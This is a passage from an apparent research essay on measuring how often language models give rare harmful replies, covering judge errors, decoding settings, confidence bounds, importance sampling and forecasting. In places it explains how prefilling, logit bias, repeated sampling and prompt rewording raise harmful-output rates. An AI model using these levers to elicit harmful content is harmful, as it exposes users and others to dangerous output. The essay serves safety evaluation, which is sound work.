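| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A judge that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would make 63% of wholly safe prompts look unsafe after 10,000 replies to each. The same judge would raise the average measured probability of harm by only 0.01 percentage points. To wrongly flag at most 1% of safe prompts, it could wrongly flag only about one reply in a million.

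A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 can't explain all of Angell and colleagues' results. If their judge had made independent mistakes at that rate, it would have flagged at least 63% of the requests for each of the five models. It flagged only 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, and even if all of those were false alarms, the rate would be about one in 50,000. At that lower rate, about 68% of the requests would still have produced a truly harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B.

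This calculation assumes the judge is equally reliable for every model, which may not be true. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* compares the StrongREJECT judge, which Angell and colleagues also used, with the HarmBench judge on about 5.3 million replies. The difference between their verdicts varied by up to 24 percentage points depending on which model wrote the replies. Many of those replies came from jailbreak attempts, so the differences may be smaller for plain requests. Some of the gap between Llama and Olmo could still come from the judge.

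Mistakes may not be independent either. If a model keeps repeating the same refusal and the judge always gives the same text the same label, 10,000 copies carry no more risk of a false alarm than one, and the formula overstates the problem. But some judges label identical text inconsistently. Larsen found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, at its default temperature, gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. With such a judge, even a stock refusal could eventually cause a false alarm.

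In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much the judge can matter. They sent 50 AdvBench requests, word for word, to Llama 2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023. They sampled 100 replies to each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. They also had results for one sampled reply per request from their main benchmark.

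| How they judged the replies | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase from a list of refusals | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions | 0% | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | Not reported | About 42% |

All three automatic judges gave the model a perfect score with one reply per request, but the result ranged from 50% to 100% with 100 replies. The search for refusal phrases did worst because it counted any reply without such a phrase as harmful, including incoherent text that merely contained words from the request.

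If the informal reading was right, 21 of the 50 requests led to a harmful reply and 29 did not. The classifier flagged 40 requests, so it must have flagged at least 19 of those 29. A false alarm rate of about 1% per reply could cause this. Repeated sampling revealed real harm that the single replies had missed, but the choice of judge could double the apparent amount.

Judges are especially unreliable on the kind of reply that repeated sampling tends to turn up. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), different judges' scores for the same models had a correlation of 0.990 for unnecessary refusals but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. The judges disagreed mostly about replies with partial disclaimers, indirect help or safety warnings. In an example from Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B was asked how to make a fake passport. It warned that this was illegal, then offered "general steps"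 for educational purposes. Their judge scored the reply at 0.75, just enough to count as harmful.

The studies dealt with judge error in different ways. Scholten and colleagues assumed a perfect judge in their mathematical framework, so their limits on the probability of harm do not account for judging mistakes. Angell and colleagues acknowledged judge error as a limitation. Larsen compared two judges, which agreed on 89.1% of labels, and measured how often one of them was inconsistent. Prasad and Pal used a panel of six models. Nguyen and colleagues compared three automatic methods and checked replies by hand, though they described the check as subjective.

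*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* recommends that people read the replies the judge flags as harmful, and that researchers account for false alarms when a test draws many replies. Reading the flagged replies is practical when harm is rare, because only a small share of the replies needs checking. It can't find harmful replies that the judge missed.

Another option is to require several flagged replies before counting a prompt as unsafe. Suppose the judge makes false alarms independently at a rate of one per 10,000 replies, and a prompt counts as unsafe only if the judge flags at least five of its 10,000 replies. The share of wholly safe prompts that count as unsafe then falls from 63% to about 0.4%. If the judge catches all real harm, the test still finds about 98% of prompts that produce a harmful reply one time in 1,000, but only about 5% of those that produce one in 10,000.

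## How deployed decoding settings change the harmful probability

A safety test measures a model under particular decoding settings, but users may use the same model under different ones. Welleck and colleagues call a model together with its decoding settings a generator, and the generator determines how likely each reply is.

### Temperature favours whichever token leads

Temperature divides every token's score by a number *T* before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *s*ᵢ, its probability becomes

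*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*)

where the sum runs over all tokens *j* in the vocabulary. Raising each token's original probability to the power 1/*T*, and then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the same answer. With only two possible tokens, temperature simply raises the odds between them to the power 1/*T*.

Suppose the first token of a reply begins a refusal with probability 0.97 and begins a compliant answer with probability 0.03. The odds of compliance are 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031. A temperature of 0.7 raises these odds to the power 1/0.7, which reduces the probability of compliance to about 0.007. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, which reduces the probability to about 0.001. Top-p sampling with *p* = 0.95 reduces it to zero, because the refusing token alone holds more than 95% of the probability.

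A low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. It reduces compliance here because that token is the refusing one, but the same settings make compliance more common whenever the complying token is the most likely.

| Setting | Compliance starts at 3% | Compliance starts at 60% | Compliance starts at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 15.0% | 55.1% | 85.0% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 9.0% | 56.7% | 91.0% |
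| Temperature 1 | 3% | 60% | 97% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.7% | 64.1% | 99.3% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.1% | 69.2% | 99.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Top-p with *p* = 0.95 | 0% | 60% | 100% |

A set of test prompts usually mixes these cases, so the average can move either way. If 90 prompts start at 3% and 10 start at 60%, average compliance is 8.7% at temperature 1, 7.0% at temperature 0.5 and 10% under greedy decoding. This may partly explain why Larsen found full compliance least common at temperature 1, a result he thought might come from incoherent replies.

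The table assumes a single complying token. If six complying tokens share the 3% equally, their total falls to 0.016% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 30% at temperature 2. Temperature acts on each token separately, so both lowering and raising it change the harmful probability more when that probability is spread over many opening tokens.

Temperature also acts on every later token. Suppose that after a complying opening, the next token leads to harm with probability 0.8. At temperature 0.5, the complying opening is about 31 times rarer than at temperature 1, but the probability of harm after it rises to 0.94. The overall harmful probability still falls, from 2.4% to about 0.09%.

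### Why truncation leaves harmful replies in place

Top-p sampling removed compliance from the first column of the table, but a slightly higher cutoff would have kept it. With *p* = 0.98, the refusing token's 97% falls short of the cutoff, so the complying token stays in with its full 3%. Cloudflare's *gpt 5.4 pro*, a page on running that OpenAI model through Cloudflare's service, shows this value in use in a sample response with a temperature of 1 and a top-p value of 0.98.

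Truncation applies to one token at a time, so a reply can turn harmful through a series of tokens that each pass the cut. Top-p sampling discards a token only if more likely tokens already hold at least a share *p* of the probability, so a discarded token has a probability of at most 1 − *p*. With *p* = 0.95, any token with a probability above 5% survives.

Suppose a reply to the request for a fraudulent email begins with a refusal, continues with "but" instead of stopping (probability 6%), offers an example instead of general advice (6%), and fills in convincing details instead of placeholders (6%). If all the other tokens are nearly certain, this reply has a probability of 0.06³, or about 1 in 4,600. The setting keeps it because every token passes the cut, but removes a reply that opens with "Sure" (3%), which is about 140 times as likely.

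Truncation can make a surviving harmful reply more likely, because it redistributes the removed probability among the remaining tokens. If it removed 5% at each of 100 steps, any reply that survived would become about 170 times as likely. Whether the total harmful probability rises or falls depends on how much of the removed text was harmful.

Top-k sampling is no more reliable, because it keeps a fixed number of tokens however improbable they are. The complying token in the example therefore remains available for any *k* of 2 or more. Keeping fewer tokens helps when refusing tokens are the most probable, but Scholten and colleagues still found harmful replies from small models with *p* = 0.9.

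### What providers let developers change

The default temperature in commercial model APIs is usually 1. An earlier Anthropic API reference gave that default and allowed values from 0 to 1. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, and DeepSeek's *The Temperature Parameter* also gives 1.0 as the default. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference that covers GPT-6 models, allows values from 0 to 2 but warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting.

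Developers can no longer freely choose decoding settings for several newer models. In its *migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and top-k from their requests and guide the model with prompts instead. Google gives similar advice for its latest models, and OpenAI allows the settings in only one mode, according to *Using GPT-5.4*.

| Models | Default temperature | Can developers change it? |
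|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.0 in Anthropic's earlier reference | No, other values cause an error |
| Gemini 3 | 1.0 | Yes, but Google advises against it |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Set by Google | No, the interface ignores other values, and future models will return an error |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 in the sample from Cloudflare | Only with reasoning turned off, which is the default |
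| DeepSeek models | 1.0 | Yes, and DeepSeek recommends 0.0 to 1.5 depending on the task |

A default temperature of 1 fits the distributional view, because users receive draws from the model's full distribution, or nearly so if the provider also truncates it. DeepSeek, whose models have open weights, recommends 0.0 for coding and mathematics, 1.3 for general conversation and 1.5 for creative writing. The first setting amounts to greedy decoding and fits the modal view in its greedy sense. In the worked case, the other two would raise compliance from 3% to 6.5% and 9.0%, so a test at temperature 1 would understate the risk at these recommended settings. Ollama, a program for running open-weight models at home, has a default of 0.8, which would lower compliance to 1.3%.

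Fixed settings also limit what outside testers can do. Anyone who tests Claude Opus 5 through Anthropic's interface has to sample, so they can't compare greedy and sampled replies as researchers did with small open-weight models. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, a tester who asks for temperature 0 gets no error message and could mistake sampled replies for greedy ones.

For models that support it, OpenAI's interface lets a developer request the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. This could reveal a 3% chance that a reply opens by complying, without repeated sampling. For GPT-5.4, this option too is available only with reasoning turned off.

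Other settings can matter as much as temperature. According to OpenAI's reference, a developer can request up to 128 replies to one message. In the worked case, the chance that at least one of 128 replies begins by complying is 98% at temperature 1, 59% at 0.7 and 12% at 0.5. The reference also describes a setting that adds a number to a chosen token's score, which lets a developer ban that token or force the model to use it.

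Prefilling gives a developer even more control by letting them write the start of the model's reply. In the worked case, a developer who prefilled "Sure" would skip the step at which the model refuses 97% of the time. Anthropic and Google have removed prefilling from their newer models.

Some services also run more than one model. Anthropic offers a beta setting that automatically sends requests refused by Claude Opus 5 to another model. For example, a cybersecurity request that triggers Opus 5's safety classifiers can go to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 may also refuse or give a harmless answer, but a test of Opus 5 alone would record a refusal even when Opus 4.8 answered the user. The relevant harmful probability for such a service is therefore that of the whole system.

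### Serving only greedy replies

If sampling exposes users to rare harmful replies, an operator could serve only greedy replies instead. The modal view, at least in its greedy sense, would then be true by construction, because testers would examine the same reply that users receive. Each exact prompt would have a harmful probability of either 0 or 1, and testers could find out which with a single run.

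Greedy decoding would remove the risk that repeating a refused request eventually produces a harmful reply. A person who sent such a request 10,000 times would get the same refusal each time. A greedy service running Llama-3.1-8B would give harmful replies to only 1.6% of the requests that Angell and colleagues used, but it would do so every time those requests were sent.

Greedy decoding makes replies less varied and sometimes worse. Google warns that temperatures below 1.0 can make Gemini 3 repeat itself in a loop or perform worse, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning, because it optimised the model's reasoning for the default setting. DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 0.0 for mathematics, so the effect seems to depend on the model. Greedy decoding can also do better than sampling, as it did for Llama-3-8B on programming problems.

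Some methods work only if the model's outputs vary. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning for the same problem and takes the most common answer. With greedy decoding, every chain would be the same, so taking the most common answer would add nothing.

### Different replies at temperature 0

Even an operator who accepts these drawbacks may not get the same reply to a prompt every time. Anthropic notes that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models. The main cause is that computers round numbers, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps only four digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds up to 1,001.

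Graphics processors do many additions in parallel, and the order of those additions, which affects rounding, can change with the number of requests they handle together. One user's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" has 0.499, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

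Sampling is much less sensitive to this kind of error. If the two leading tokens were a refusal and a compliance, the swap would change the probability of compliance by only 0.001 under sampling, but from 0 to 1 under greedy decoding. Rounding will not reverse the order when the refusing token leads by 0.97 to 0.03, but a long reply has many later tokens, and some may be nearly tied. Such near-ties may explain some of the label changes that Larsen saw between runs at temperature 0.

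Engineers can remove most of this variation. Joshi and colleagues describe software from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that performs the additions in the same order however many requests arrive together. Its output is identical each time, but such software usually runs more slowly. Replies can still change when a provider replaces its hardware, updates its software or modifies the model. A greedy test result therefore applies only to the version of the whole system that was tested, and the operator would have to repeat the test after each change.

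### Users still bring variety

People who download an open-weight model can choose their own temperature and truncation, whatever settings the developer recommends. A safety test that uses greedy decoding therefore covers only the users who also decode greedily. To know the risk before release, the developer would have to test the settings that people are likely to use, including high temperatures.

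A company that keeps its weights private can control the decoder but not the prompts. Users word their requests differently, attach different documents and have different earlier conversations, so few of them send exactly the same prompt. Even with greedy decoding, they therefore get a distribution of replies, and a small change of wording can have a large effect. Suppose a greedy service gives a harmful reply to one in 1,000 wordings of a dangerous request, and a million people each choose a wording at random. About 1,000 of them get a harmful reply, the same number as if the service sampled its replies with a harmful probability of one in 1,000.

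Sampling and greedy services differ more when people share a prompt. Suppose 10,000 people copy a wording that produces harmful replies in 1% of samples, and the greedy reply is harmless. About 100 of them get a harmful reply from a sampling service, and none do from a greedy one. If the wording produces harmful replies in 60% of samples and the greedy reply is also harmful, about 6,000 people get one from the sampling service and all 10,000 do from the greedy one. Greedy decoding prevents a prompt's rare harmful replies, but it also makes a jailbreak that works once work for everyone who copies it.

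### The case for keeping the distribution

Joshi and colleagues oppose treating identical output as the default goal for language models. They argue that a model represents a distribution over replies, and that reducing it to one reply per prompt hides how uncertain the model is and how it fails. They distinguish three goals. Bitwise determinism means the same prompt always produces exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility means the frequencies of different replies stay the same across runs and machines, though individual replies vary. Semantic stability means the meaning of the reply, or its safety, stays the same when the wording changes. Joshi and colleagues want developers to prioritize the last two.

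Joshi and colleagues object on safety grounds that deterministic tests underestimate rare dangerous replies. This is a strong argument against testing a model with greedy decoding and then deploying it with sampling. It is weaker when the deployed service also uses greedy decoding, because a sampled test would count harmful replies that no user could receive. A greedy test of such a service misses harm mainly because it covers too few prompt wordings, and Joshi and colleagues call for tests that vary the prompt as well as the sample.

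Distributional reproducibility is the most important goal for a sampling service. If the harmful probability changed whenever the servers were busy, a laboratory estimate made on lightly loaded servers would be a poor guide to the risk to users. Semantic stability is close to what a safety team wants from either kind of service, but it is not enough alone, because a model that always complies with a dangerous request is perfectly stable.

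The main argument for determinism is that it helps people investigate failures. If a user reports a harmful answer, an engineer can send the same prompt, see the same answer, and check whether a fix has removed it. With sampling, the engineer might send the prompt thousands of times without seeing the harmful answer again, so its absence after a fix would prove little. Joshi and colleagues accept this, calling bitwise determinism "extremely valuable" for debugging, for checking that updates haven't broken anything, and for some scientific audits.

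An operator can sample replies and still make them exactly reproducible by recording the random seed, the settings and the model version, and using software that always adds numbers in the same order. OpenAI offered a seed setting for this purpose, but didn't guarantee identical replies and has now deprecated it. Recreating one harmful reply shows what went wrong in that case, but an engineer has to run the prompt with many different seeds to find out how often similar replies occur.

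## How to show that harmful replies are rare

If an engineer runs a prompt with thousands of different seeds and sees no harmful reply, that is some evidence that the probability of a harmful reply is low. On the distributional view, the engineer then has to use the number of runs to work out how high the probability could still be, and compare it with the threshold that the exposure allows.

### No harmful reply in *n* samples

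If the harmful probability is *H*, then *n* independent replies are all harmless with probability (1 − *H*)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any value of *H* that would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out solves (1 − *H*)ⁿ = 0.05, so the 95% upper bound is

*H* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1,024 harmless replies, the number that Scholten and colleagues normally drew per question, the bound is 0.3%. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which gives their bound of 0.45% for a question with no leaks.

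Showing that *H* is below one in a million takes about three million replies to a single prompt, all of them harmless. For the 313 requests that Angell and colleagues used, that is about 940 million replies per model, 300 times as many as they drew. Showing that *H* is below 10⁻⁸, which keeps the chance of any harmful reply in a million draws below 1%, takes about 300 million replies per prompt. If a test as large as the deployment found no harmful replies, the deployment could still produce an average of three.

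Measuring a small probability is harder than bounding it, because the tester has to observe some harmful replies. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that if a harmful reply has probability *H*, ordinary sampling produces one per 1/*H* samples on average. An estimate with a typical error of 10% needs about 100 harmful replies, which means sampling about 100 million replies if *H* is one in a million.

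### The Clopper–Pearson interval

When a test does find harmful replies, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives a lower and an upper limit. Suppose *x* of *n* replies are harmful. The upper limit *u* is the harmful probability at which a count of *x* or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance:

Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *u*ᵏ × (1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025, over *k* = 0 to *x*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* replies are harmful. The lower limit solves the same equation with *k* running from *x* to *n*, and is zero when *x* is zero.

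| Harmful replies in 10,000 | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.037% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.00025% to 0.056% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.048% to 0.18% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.81% to 1.2% |

The first row gives 3.7/*n* instead of 3/*n* because the interval splits its 5% chance of error between its two ends. A tester who only wants an upper limit can put all 5% at the upper end, which gives 3/*n*.

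The guarantee is that if testers used the procedure many times, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true probability of a harmful reply, however small it was. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that one particular model's true probability lies within its interval. That chance would also depend on what the testers knew about the model beforehand.

Choosing which results to report invalidates the guarantee. A model that gives a harmful reply 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of giving 3,000 replies with no harmful ones. If a developer tests ten versions of a model, each with this same rate of harm, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass and be released.

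Each interval also covers only one prompt, under the decoding settings used in the test. With separate 95% bounds for 313 requests, about 16 could be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, a tester can divide the 5% by 313, which raises the 3 in the rule of three to 8.7. The interval bounds the rate at which the judge flags replies, so if the judge misses half of all harmful replies, the upper bound on the true rate of harmful replies is twice as high.

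### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of replies needed by drawing them from a second model that gives harmful replies more often, then correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues use a modified copy of the model they are testing. For each prompt, they draw *k* replies from the copy and have the judge label them. For every harmful reply, they compute the probability that the original model would have given exactly that reply, and divide it by the probability that the copy gave it. Harmless replies count as zero. The estimate is the average:

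estimate of *H* = (1/*k*) × Σ *J*(*x*, *y*ᵢ) × *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*)/*q*(*y*ᵢ | *x*)

Here *p* is the probability of a reply under the original model, *q* is its probability under the copy, and *J* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. The copy produces each reply with probability *q*, so multiplying by *p*/*q* corrects this to *p*. The estimate therefore equals, on average, the original model's probability of giving a harmful reply.

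Suppose the original model's only harmful reply is a fraudulent email, which it gives with probability 0.001, and the copy gives the same email half the time. Each draw of the email from the copy counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and every other draw counts as zero, so the average is 0.001. A hundred draws from the copy give a typical error of 10%, whereas sampling directly from the original would take about 100,000 draws to be as accurate.

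Real copies do much worse than this, because they don't write harmful replies in the same proportions as the original. The ideal copy would give only harmful replies, in exactly the original's proportions. Every weight would then equal *H*, so a single draw would be enough to find it. Building it would require knowing *H* in advance, so Angell and colleagues try several versions on a tenth of the requests and keep the one that seems closest to the ideal. The version that produces the most harm isn't necessarily the best, because the original may almost never write those replies.

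The method also requires shared support on harmful replies, which means that the copy must be able to give every harmful reply that the original can give. If the copy could never write a certain kind of harmful reply, no number of draws would reveal it, and the estimate would be too low.

Nearly the same problem arises with harmful replies that the copy can write but almost never writes. Suppose the original has a 0.001 probability of writing a harmful reply, split equally between two emails, and the copy writes the first email in half of its draws and the second in one draw per million. A test of 1,000 draws will usually miss the second email and give an estimate of about 0.0005. In about one test in 1,000, the second email appears with a weight of 500, and the estimate jumps to about 0.5. The estimate is correct on average over all possible tests, but almost every test gives an estimate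 of about half the true risk, and nothing in its results reveals the mistake.

Angell and colleagues checked their importance sampling estimates for five open-weight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters against 10,000 direct samples per request. Importance sampling generally matched the direct results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. They also estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flattered users or made up facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling did at least as well as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer than made-up facts.

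Their comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful reply, which was about 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. The evidence for the method is therefore good for probabilities down to about one in 10,000, but nobody has checked its much smaller estimates, such as 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one request. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude or Gemini.

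### Other ways to save samples

One can also sample from a blend of the original model and the modified copy. In the 2026 post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri mix the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a modified copy that complies more often. They start near the original and increase the copy's share until the blend complies at least half the time. Then they reduce the share in steps, measuring compliance at each one, until none of the sampled replies (rollouts) comply. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line, which they extend to the original model to estimate its rate. If compliance were 40% with a 60% share of the copy and 4% with a 40% share, the line would predict 0.04% with no copy.

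A test of the method used HarmBench requests that Qwen 3 4B had never complied with in 100 rollouts. The method had to distinguish requests that got at least one compliant reply in 100,000 rollouts from those that got none. It was scored on how often it gave a request from the first group a higher estimate than a request from the second. It did as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts.

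That saving applies to sorting requests by risk. It is little evidence that the estimated probabilities are right, because the sorting would be just as good if every estimate were ten times too high. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere. They also report beating importance sampling, but the version they tested drew from one fixed copy, whereas Angell and colleagues searched for a better one.

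Some methods need no second model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and periodically shifts effort towards partial replies that look more likely to end in harm. Such a method might replace a partial reply that begins to comply with ten copies, each carrying a tenth of its weight, so that the copying doesn't inflate the estimate. Liu and colleagues report better efficiency and reliability than direct sampling on safety tasks with small and large models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics that favour replies with unusual scores. As Angell and colleagues point out, its experiments measured the readability of children's stories from a small model, so the evidence for safety is indirect.

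### Adding up the harmful branches

An importance-sampling estimate of the probability of a harmful reply can be too high or too low. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful replies that a search has found gives a lower bound on that probability, as long as the judge is right that those replies are harmful.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) describe a program that builds part of the tree of possible replies. At each step, the program picks a promising partial reply, gets the model's next-token probabilities and adds the most likely continuations to the tree. When the judge labels a partial reply harmful, the program adds that partial reply's probability to a running total and stops exploring the branch. This counts every continuation as harmful, because Nazeri and colleagues assume that once a reply becomes harmful,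 it stays harmful whatever follows.

The program ranks partial replies by their probability and by how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity during harmful replies. This ranking only affects where the program looks first. If the ranking is poor, the total grows slowly, but the total still never exceeds the true probability of a harmful reply.

The search and direct sampling each had a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens. Direct sampling found no harmful replies to any of the four requests below, so its lower limit was always zero. These results are for temperature 1 and top-*k* sampling with *k* = 10.

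| Request | Model | 95% interval from direct sampling | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to 5.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Ingredients of the same explosive for authorised, peaceful use | Phi-4 | 0 to 26.4% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Software packages for hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to 9.2% | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| How to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to 10.2% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

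Judging by the width of the intervals, direct sampling produced only about 12 to 70 replies per request, so it was unlikely to find rare harmful replies. For the first three requests, the judge only checked for any of three listed words, so a reply that mentioned one of them in passing would have counted as harmful.

Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful replies they found that the model can't be certified as safe. That follows only if "safe" means a harmful probability of exactly zero, a standard no model can meet under plain sampling. If Phi-4's true harmful probability were 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, a trillion draws would produce 0.02 harmful replies on average. The true probability could be far higher, but the bound doesn't show that it is.

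### Why a lower bound can't prove safety

A model fails if the lower bound on its probability of a harmful reply exceeds the threshold. For example, if an operator can accept one harmful reply in a million and the search finds harmful branches with a total probability of one in 1,000, the model fails whatever the rest of the tree contains. A bound below the threshold doesn't show that the model passes, because the unexplored branches may be harmful too. Suppose a search has found harmful replies with a total probability of 0.2% and harmless ones with a total of 60%. The remaining 39.8% is unexplored, so the probability of a harmful reply could be anywhere from 0.2% to 40%.

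To prove that a model is safe, a tester has to show that harmless replies make up almost all of the probability. This takes much more work than proving a model unsafe, because a harmless opening can still lead to a harmful reply, so the search has to follow every branch to its end. Suppose the most likely reply is 100 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.9. That reply has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, so the tester would have to examine at least about 38,000 complete replies to leave only a millionth of the probability unexplored.

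In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute upper and lower bounds on the probability of a harmful reply by always exploring the most probable unfinished reply. They tested five open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts with added instructions meant to provoke harmful output. A prompt counted as safe if the probability of a harmful reply was at most 10%, which is a lenient standard. In a test for toxic text with replies of up to 32 tokens, they certified 142 of 300 prompts as safe for Qwen3-4B and 54 as unsafe, leaving 104 undecided. This approach looks far from able to certify a harmful probability below one in a million for replies of several hundred tokens.

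Kapoor and colleagues use a small tree of possible replies to compare models that look equally safe under greedy decoding. They gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to four open-weight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and none of the greedy replies was harmful. For each request, they then built a tree to a depth of eight tokens, keeping at most the two most likely tokens at each step, and added up the probability of the branches that a judge labelled harmful.

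| Model | Harmful greedy replies | Harmful probability found in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 |

The gap between Mistral and the others is large enough to matter, and greedy decoding did not show it at all. The figures are less reliable as estimates of harm. Eight tokens are rarely enough to contain dangerous instructions, so the judge was mostly guessing how a reply would continue. Some replies judged harmful might have turned out harmless, and the figures could also miss replies that turned harmful after the eighth token or started with a token that the tree left out.

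### One wording is weak evidence about another

Even a perfect measurement for one prompt may be a poor guide to the same request in other words. Angell and colleagues found shifts of several orders of magnitude for requests besides the one about xenophobia, where the estimate for Phi-4 rose 200,000-fold. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the worst of 25 rewordings raised the estimate from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻³ for Llama-3.1-8B and from zero to 0.14 for Qwen2.5-7B.

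Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the risk, so the study checked the result by direct sampling. For 100 of the requests, it drew 100 replies to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate.

| Model | Original wording: requests with a harmful reply | Worst rewording: requests with a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
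| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The effect is real, but some rewordings also soften the request. One original prompt asks for help with a credit card dispute to "trick" a shop into giving a refund. The rewording leaves out the trick and asks how to proceed legally. A model that answers only the second version may be responding sensibly to a different question. Angell and colleagues consider the rewordings generally equivalent in meaning, and many of their printed examples are equivalent.

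A tester therefore needs a way to get from measured prompts to new ones. Suppose a share *F* of the prompts in a test have a harmful probability of at most τ. If new prompts come from the same source, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − *F*ⁿ

If 99.9% of test prompts have a 10% or lower probability of a harmful reply, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 new prompts will include at least one above 10%. Angell and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on their 7,725 rewordings. They used a random 30% to predict the worst prompts among the other 70%, and the predictions were close.

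This was an easy test, because the split was random and most of the "unseen" prompts were rewordings of requests the method had already been given. The formula also can't predict anything worse than the worst prompt in the test, since *F* is 1 for any τ above that level.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues forecast how high the probability of a harmful reply would get if they tested more prompts. They measure this probability for each test prompt, then fit a curve to the ten highest values. In their formula, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is about 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third again for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of about 0.2% for 10,000 prompts and 1.7%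 for 100,000.

One test of forecasting rare harmful replies used generated requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. To save computation, it measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of all harmful replies. It used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability of that sentence for any prompt in a larger set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts, was too low 72% of the time.

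Tracking a single sentence is a poor way to measure harm, because the same information can be worded in many ways. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku instead sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt and counted those that contained a keyword indicating harm. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, much better than in the main experiment, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would produce harmful replies more than half the time. Easier conditions may explain some of the improvement, since forecasts of a common harm can't be off by as many orders of magnitude.

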